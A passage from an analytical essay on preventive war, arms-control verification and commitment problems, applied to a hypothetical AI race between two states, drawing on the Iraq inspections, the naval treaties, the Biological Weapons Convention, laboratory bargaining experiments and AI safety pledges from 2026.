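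In their account, Saddam resisted inspections because he feared for his life. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Most of the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that mattered to his security. Senior American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign of guilt, when Iraq was complying and protecting other secrets.

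The recordings and the pattern of obstruction make this a persuasive account of Saddam's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war if inspections had posed no danger to him. This is less certain, because the United States had been trying to remove Saddam for years and might have found other reasons to distrust a clean report. The investigators who settled the matter also worked after his government had fallen, so their success is weak evidence of what he could safely have allowed.

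Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and the two were hard to tell apart. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing this would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

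During the Cold War, negotiators found a way to make inspections reveal less. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban land-based intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. Later it proposed close monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type but revealed nothing about permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership also came to think that its generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than anything the Americans could exploit in a war. The two states signed the treaty in 1987.

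According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the last two centuries. The problem therefore arose in very important cases, though it did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The sensor seems the most useful precedent for A and B because it revealed the one fact needed to verify compliance with the treaty and very little else.

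### Limiting what B can see anyway

The naval treaties suggest that A and B should limit things that each can observe without the other's help. A ban on interfering with power grids partly meets this condition, because B can check its own grid, and a foreclosure guarantee such as publishing the flaws would let B test its own repairs. Neither side could check a ban on possessing the method without the other's help. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships.

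If the method needs a huge computing centre, A and B could limit the centres instead. The longer a centre takes to build, the more likely B is to notice it. If B has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a hidden building site in any period, it has a 67 per cent chance of noticing one that takes five periods to finish. But a computing centre that trains the method may look the same from outside as one that forecasts the weather. To avoid having to tell them apart, A and B could ban all large centres. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1920s, when the powers could have made hidden mechanised forces easy to spot by banning all motor vehicles. Nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries for this, and A and B might be just as unwilling to give up large computing centres. Even with a total ban, B wouldn't know how far A's researchers had got.

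### Sanctions on those who signed

A and B could also reserve punishment for states that have signed. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who race in pairs for a large prize. Each can take precautions, which cost money and time, or skip them and risk a disaster that destroys its winnings. If skipping them makes a developer one and a half times as fast, everyone is better off skipping them when the risk of disaster is below a third. When the risk is between a third and about 78 per cent, everyone is better off taking precautions, but developers tend to skip them. Above that, developers take precautions anyway.

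A rule that punishes every developer who skips precautions slows down useful work when the risk is low, and early in a race nobody knows how high the risk is. In a model by Han and colleagues, developers choose whether to sign a pledge, and signatories can punish only those who sign and then break it. Developers in the model mostly take precautions when they matter and race freely when they don't, partly because some signatories take precautions only if their rival has signed too. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign the pledge and break it.

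B benefits by learning from A's refusal to sign that it shouldn't restrain itself in return. The model doesn't help B catch an A that signs and cheats, because everyone in the model sees every breach. It also covers precautions during the race, not what the winner does afterwards.

### Revealing strength on conditions

Strength itself may also be easier to reveal if A can control what B does with the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can bind themselves to disclose private information only if the other side has made suitable commitments. It gives conditions under which such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. In an earlier example, B didn't know whether A would win 40 or 80 per cent of the time, and risked war by offering too little. With conditional disclosure, A could wait to reveal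 that it was strong until B had committed to making an acceptable offer and not using the information to prepare for war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton implement the device with computer programs that can respond to each other's code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that the two sides' commitments may be incompatible. Governments face a more basic difficulty, because a cabinet has no source code and can change its mind. B can use the device to learn what A knows once both commitments are binding, but A and B still need a way to bind themselves.

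Another possibility is an inspector that forgets what it saw. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine generals who tour each other's bases, agree on who would win a war, and then take a pill that erases everything they saw, so neither can use the other's secrets in a later attack. This is an informal illustration, not a model they solve, but it suggests a practical version. An AI system would take the general's place and run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The system could examine A's files, report a conclusion and delete the rest.

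This would reduce the conflict between transparency and security in much the same way as the missile sensor, but wouldn't remove it, because the inspector's conclusion may itself be dangerous. If the inspector reports that A will soon be much stronger, the report might lead B to attack. Schlegel and Sun also acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from such chips by measuring their timing and memory use. The problem is worse in the running example, where B would have little reason to trust a sealed chip because A is developing a method of breaking into computers and might be able to open it.

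### Undeclared projects

The same hardware could help to verify an agreement about AI. Schlegel and Sun explain that a chip can prove to outsiders which program or AI model it is running without revealing the model's contents. They cite tests in which sealed processing on Nvidia's Hopper chips reduced performance by no more than about 7 per cent. A could therefore use such chips to show B that a declared data centre was running only models that both sides had approved, although B would learn nothing about chips that A hadn't declared.

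Better inspection of declared sites can achieve only so much, because A can choose to cheat elsewhere. Suppose inspectors and sealed chips would catch 95 per cent of breaches at declared sites, while B's spies would catch 20 per cent of breaches anywhere else. With false alarms in 5 per cent of periods, the agreement can deter A from cheating for a gain of up to about 5.6 at a declared site, but only 0.9 at a hidden one. Inspecting the declared sites still helps if it forces A to buy a second set of chips and hire a second team in secret, because this makes cheating more expensive and gives B's spies more to find.

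Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders discovered it only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. The discovery made it harder for Iraq to show that it had stopped. By 2002, American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence of continuing programmes, but this did not reassure them, because they expected Iraq to hide any programmes well. If A had once been caught with a secret laboratory, a clean inspection might not reassure B either.

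## What experiments, past agreements and current pledges show

According to Fearon and Powell, a government that cares a lot about the future is more likely to attack a rival that is about to overtake it. Historians can't measure how much a government cares about the future, but an experimenter can control how much players care by telling them how likely their game is to continue.

### Bargaining with a rival who is about to get stronger

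Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), had 72 students play Fearon's model for money. In each period, a student playing A offers a student playing B a share of $1. If B refuses, each pays 20 cents, and a computer picks a winner who gets the whole dollar in that period and every later one. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning in the first period, but only 30 per cent from the second period on. The game continued after each period with probability 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the other half.

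The longer game lasts 3.3 periods on average, so refusing the first offer is worth about 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = $2.13 to B. If B accepts, it gets at most $1 now and can expect only about 56 cents from later periods, because A then has no reason to leave B more than it could expect from fighting with a 30 per cent chance of winning. B should therefore refuse any first offer. In the shorter game, later periods matter much less, and B should accept any offer of about 73 cents or more.

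Each student played 11 opponents, then played each of them again. In the second round of matches, B refused 63 per cent of first offers in the longer game and 51 per cent in the shorter one. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it was much clearer for offers of 70 cents or more, where B refused 61 per cent in the longer game and 35 per cent in the shorter one.

B refused more often in the longer game, as the model predicts, but the predicted refusal rates are 100 per cent in the longer game and zero in the shorter one. Some of the refusals in the shorter game make sense, because A offered only 63 cents on average, which is less than B should accept. It's harder to explain why B accepted 39 per cent of the high offers in the longer game, when fighting paid better on average. Some students may have preferred a sure gain to a gamble.

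Tingley also ran the longer game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on how repetition can sustain cooperation. The lecture doesn't seem to have made them more peaceful. Those who heard it refused about 9 percentage points more often, although the margin of error includes no difference.

### Patience when one fight settles everything

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports an experiment with 72 students in Los Angeles in which neither side is rising or declining. In each round, two students compete for 100 points, and each spends 30 points to stay armed. If both choose to settle, they split the 100 points equally, which leaves each with 20 after arms. If either chooses conflict, the fight destroys 30 of the 100 points and a random draw decides who gets the other 70. The winner then collects all 100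 points in every later round without spending any on arms, while the loser gets nothing.

In a single round, settling is worth 20 to each student and fighting is worth 5 on average. If the game continues with probability 0.5, settling is worth 40 in total and fighting 55. At 0.75 the figures are 80 and 155. Fighting is worth more than settling whenever the probability is above one third, because a longer game has more rounds in which students who settle pay for arms and a winner would not.

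| Chance that the game continues | Students choosing conflict | Pairs in which both settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 8% |

McBride and Skaperdas took these probabilities from an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, who found that people cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the game is more likely to continue. Patience therefore encourages cooperation when a victim can retaliate in the next round, but discourages it when one fight can remove the victim for good. Lock-in caused the same reversal in the argument from taking turns.

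The first row of the table is also worrying because nearly half the pairs fought in the one-round game, although both students would have done better by settling. Only about a quarter of the students chose conflict, but a pair fought if either student chose it.

The students could choose only between fighting and an armed peace, and they chose only once per game, so they couldn't build trust over several rounds. A and B would have other choices and could build trust over repeated rounds, at least until one of them could make its lead permanent.

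### Making the promise binding

If war breaks out because the rising side can't bind itself, then letting it do so should prevent the war. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested this in *Preventive Wars* with 230 students in Nanjing. At each of two stages, the rising player offers a split of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner gets all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight at the first stage but only a 30 per cent chance at the second.

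The declining player can therefore expect 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting at the first stage, one more than the rising player can offer then. In another version, the declining player's initial chance of winning was 70 per cent, so fighting is worth 9 tokens and a first offer of 9 or 10 should be enough. In a third, the chances were the same as in the original game, but the rising player made a binding second offer at the start.

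| Version | Prediction | Rounds with a preventive war |
|---|---|---|
| Large shift, no binding offer | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift, no binding offer | Peace | 41.0% |
| Large shift, binding second offer | Peace | 44.3% |

The binding offer helped, but much less than the theory predicts. One reason is that rising players often promised too little. In 42 per cent of cases, their two offers added up to less than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from fighting. About 60 per cent of those offers led to war, but so did 32 per cent of the offers that were large enough. A could likewise bind itself securely to terms that B finds inadequate, or offer good terms and still be attacked.

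Without the binding offer, players could announce a plan for the second stage, but the announcements had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought. The declining players were right to ignore them, because rising players who reached the second stage offered about half a token out of 10 on average. Most of these rising players had been generous at the first stage, when they needed to be.

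Abbink and colleagues also ran two other versions of the experiment. In one, the players could exchange messages for two minutes before each round. In the other, the same two players were paired in the same roles for all 20 rounds. Both changes reduced the number of preventive wars. It isn't obvious why chatting helps when announcing a plan doesn't. The effect of repeated pairing is easier to understand, since a rising player who took everything in one round would face the same opponent in the next. Repetition might not help A and B in the same way, because they might not get a second round after a breakthrough.

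In another version of the experiment, fighting cost 9 tokens instead of 5, which almost eliminated preventive wars as long as the first offer was large enough. This fits Powell's model, in which B doesn't attack if a war would destroy enough of what the two sides are dividing.

### When players can't see each other's strength

There is less experimental evidence on hidden strength. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, reports that a commitment problem sharply increases conflict, but that private information makes no significant difference when power is shifting. The private information was apparently about the cost of fighting, not about who would win. The result also doesn't mean that private information is harmless in general, because uncertainty can't make conflict much more likely if B already has enough reason to attack.

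Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) ran a different experiment in which players could stockpile weapons. Deterrence was stronger when players couldn't observe each other's stocks, and a balance of power helped to keep the peace. Presumably a player who can't see the other side's weapons has to allow for there being many. That would help a weak B that wants A to leave it alone, though less so if A believed that one surprise attack could disable whatever B was hiding.

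Economic prospects may matter too. In an experiment by Villeval and colleagues, two rivals chose whether to keep the status quo or challenge it. Conflict was most common when economic prospects were declining and least common when they were improving. This is mildly encouraging for a technology that could make both sides richer, as long as the follower also expects to benefit.

### What students can tell us about governments

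The students in Tingley's experiment earned about $20 for an hour's work, and those in Nanjing about $10. No lives were at risk if an offer failed. With stakes this low, the 57 per cent attack rate is not a reliable estimate of how often governments in B's position would attack.

The comparisons within each experiment are more useful than the rates. If students fight more often when the game is likely to continue, and nothing else has changed, at least some people respond to the incentive Fearon described. Tingley argues that we have no clear reason to expect political leaders to respond in the opposite direction. That seems right, though a cabinet facing a real war would weigh many things these games leave out, such as allies, reputation and possible nuclear retaliation.

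Tingley's students also had practice. On the first pass through their opponents, they refused about the same share of offers in both games (54 and 55 per cent), and the difference appeared only on the second pass. Governments have advisers and historical precedents, but they seldom get to practise a shift in power against a dozen rivals. They may therefore behave more like the students did on the first pass, when the theory predicted their decisions less well.

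### Expected shifts and real wars

Statistical work on real wars avoids the problem of small stakes, but it has to measure what leaders expected. Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), built a statistical model to estimate how strong each state was likely to become. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, another state was more likely to start a war against it.

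This supports the pessimists and is more relevant than a correlation between war and past changes in power, because Powell's argument is about what B expects. But the estimates are the researchers' forecasts, and leaders may have expected something else. Such forecasts also work best when strength grows in familiar ways. They would probably not have accounted for a secret intrusion method, and B might have missed it too.

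Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that theorists exaggerate the danger because they treat the rising state as passive. In Fuerst's models, a rising state that fears an attack has good reason to reassure its rival, and often succeeds. This is consistent with Bell and Johnson's result, because reassurance could prevent many wars and still leave rising states at greater risk than others.

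Fuerst also finds that sunk costs are useless as reassurance when power is shifting, and Patell and Guest later reached the same conclusion for a leader in AI. Political promises that are damaging to break and limits on the rising state's strength can both work. In Fuerst's models, they work because they reduce the commitment problem, not because they reveal the rising state's intentions. This is useful for A and B, since B can rarely be sure what A's next government will want.

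### Battleships that everyone could count

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 illustrates what an agreement can achieve when strength is visible. Britain then had the largest navy, the United States was catching up, and Japan was some way behind both. The treaty fixed their battleship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and largely stopped the construction of new battleships for ten years.

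The powers could count each other's battleships without inspectors, and the treaty required them to tell each other when they began a replacement ship and how heavy it would be. A ship's weight was harder to check than the number of ships, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers turned out heavier than the treaty allowed. But a few thousand extra tons on a cruiser didn't change who would win a war.

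The ratio left Japan permanently behind the two stronger navies, so the treaty gave it some protection by banning new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. Without stronger bases there, the United States would have found it hard to fight Japan in Japanese waters. The United States therefore kept a larger fleet but gave up part of its ability to use that fleet against Japan, which is a limited version of the foreclosure guarantee that Patell and Guest describe.

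The limits on battleships lasted until the end of 1936. The treaty hadn't limited the number of cruisers, so the powers competed in those until they agreed on further limits in 1930. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. By then its leaders were no longer willing to accept a smaller navy, and the visibility of warships couldn't change that. But because of the notice period and the slow pace of shipbuilding, Japan's withdrawal surprised nobody. Japan then built the largest battleships in the world behind screens, and the United States didn't learn their true size until much later. So the powers could see each other's battleships in the 1920s partly because they allowed it.

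It is hard to say how much the treaty restrained its signatories, because they all wanted to save money after the First World War, and the American Congress might not have paid for the fleet that the United States gave up. The treaty probably made it easier to stop building because each government could see that the others had stopped.

### Biological weapons that nobody could count

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling them. It has no inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

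The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research. Vaccine and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment, and neither has to be large enough to attract attention.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Clear evidence of the wider programme came only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

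The basic condition for restraint partly explains this. If an alarm is no more likely when A cheats than when it complies, the agreement can't deter any breach, however patient the parties are. For many years the Soviet programme was close enough to invisible for this to apply. Outsiders learned most about it from a defector, as they did with Iraq's biological weapons.

Cheating was hard to detect, and even when the United States strongly suspected it, the country didn't go back to making biological weapons. It had given them up largely because it saw little military use for them alongside its nuclear weapons. That made American restraint very reliable, but it also meant that the Soviet Union had little to lose by cheating, since a threat to resume racing works only if the follower would want to race.

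The Soviet Union broke its promise not to build the weapons and took a large secret lead, but there is no good evidence that it ever used them against the United States. It had strong reasons not to, since the United States could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. So a state may break a limit on developing weapons and still not use them if the victim can retaliate in some other way. Nuclear weapons would give B similar reassurance, but only if A's intrusion method couldn't disable them.

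### How West Germany reassured France

In 1949 France was stronger than West Germany. As one of the occupying powers, it could delay or block German rearmament, but everyone could see that Germany would eventually recover. Fuerst argues that the West German government feared French preventive action and therefore tried to reassure France, which then accepted a limited German army. France could have taken such action without going to war, since refusing its consent would have done a lot of damage to German hopes.

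West Germany first joined the European Coal and Steel Community with France and four other countries. It then agreed to a European army in which German soldiers would serve under joint command. France had proposed this army, but the French parliament rejected it in August 1954.

The settlement that replaced it came into force in May 1955. West Germany joined the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and placed its forces under NATO command. It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and an agency of the Western European Union, a smaller alliance, could check compliance. West Germany also promised never to use force to reunify Germany or change its borders. Of the three cases, only this one included an explicit promise about how the rising state would use its strength.

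That promise alone would have given France little assurance, but West Germany had also made it hard to break. A German government that wanted to attack would first have had to take its army out of NATO command and start producing the weapons it had renounced, and France would probably have noticed. The settlement combined a promise about the use of force with visible limits on capability, much as Chadefaux's model suggests A and B should.

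France also had outside protection. Britain promised to keep forces on the continent, and American troops stayed in Germany. These forces protected France from West Germany as well as West Germany from the Soviet Union. This probably mattered at least as much as anything the Germans promised, and A and B might have no such protector.

Fuerst compares this case with two failures. Between 1933 and 1938, Nazi Germany saw that France was unwilling to act and used its growing strength to extract concessions. Between 1952 and 1956, Egypt was growing stronger but didn't reassure Israel, largely for domestic reasons, and Israel attacked. The comparison with the 1930s is especially useful because it involves the same two countries. A rising state has a reason to offer reassurance only if its rival might otherwise act, and France didn't act in 1936. But the two German governments also wanted very different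 things. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, saw his country's future in an alliance with France, and might have offered much the same terms even if he had feared French action less.

France was better placed than the Soviet Union's rivals because it could insist on limits while Germany was still weak, and because the limits covered things that were hard to hide, such as steelworks and army divisions. Neither advantage would help if A had already finished its method in secret.

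### What AI companies have promised

No existing agreement about AI closely resembles the pact between A and B, but several pledges from 2026 deal with parts of the problem. In February, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous capabilities. The earlier version had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

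This makes some sense in the race models. A company that stops while a rival is right behind it may just give the rival the lead, whereas a company far ahead has room to be careful. But the condition depends on relative strength, which Anthropic has to judge for itself and outsiders can't easily check. The condition also doesn't cover how Anthropic would use a lead it kept. If the leading companies stay close together, the condition for a pause may rarely be met.

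In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators whatever its rivals did. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, whose company xAI is another rival, posted "Dario is right".

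Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less keen. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model by itself. One large company outside an agreement gives every member a reason to worry about falling behind. Altman could also match Amodei much more easily on evaluators than on pace, since a company can let evaluators in without giving up its competitive position.

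Evaluators inside each company could still help with a later agreement, because they would see unreleased models and might be able to confirm that a company was keeping to a limit. But the same access could reveal trade secrets or show one company how far ahead another was, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

### What governments have promised

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed what the White House called an accord on super intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

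The accord isn't necessarily worthless, but it isn't clear what a company would lose by breaking it beyond some reputation. It is also about how companies run themselves. An auditor might catch an employee misusing a system, but that wouldn't stop the American government from using the same system against another country.

The closest thing to talks between A and B is the planned dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September, which includes a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They set November as the deadline for their next exchange.

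A channel for discussing incidents could reduce false alarms. If B's power grid fails, B can ask A about it before deciding that A has broken the pact. B has little reason to believe a simple denial, but A may be able to offer evidence, or to warn B when one of A's own systems has got out of control. With fewer false alarms, an agreement could also deter breaches that are more tempting. But the two governments would first have to agree on terms to comply with.

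Nearly all of these pledges are about how companies develop AI, or about talking when something goes wrong. None stops a company or government that gets ahead from using its lead against a rival. Limits on development can support a promise not to exploit a lead, as the German case suggests, but only if they slow the leader enough that the follower can still respond.

### Who is ahead, and by how much?

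The argument from taking turns is strongest when leads are short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. If leads in the illustration were that short, the leader would have good reason to hold back, as long as exploiting the lead would hurt the follower more than it helped the leader.

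The count is encouraging, but the companies were not interfering with each other's laboratories, and a leader that used its model to sabotage the others might stay ahead much longer. The count may also be misleading about countries, because China gets no closer to taking the lead when it passes from one American company to another.

Some of the changes may not mean much either, because the scores depend on how the tests are run. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies,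 but a government that wanted to know the most the system could do might care more about the higher one.

Tests can also become unreliable as AI systems improve. METR, a non-profit organisation, measures systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take skilled people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At least one model had already reached that range. The measurements are therefore least reliable for the strongest systems, which rivals most need to compare.

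A better test would still measure only part of relative strength. Whether A could defeat B also depends on how well B has protected its networks, how many computers each side can use and what each has kept secret, so A and B could agree on every published score and still each expect to win.
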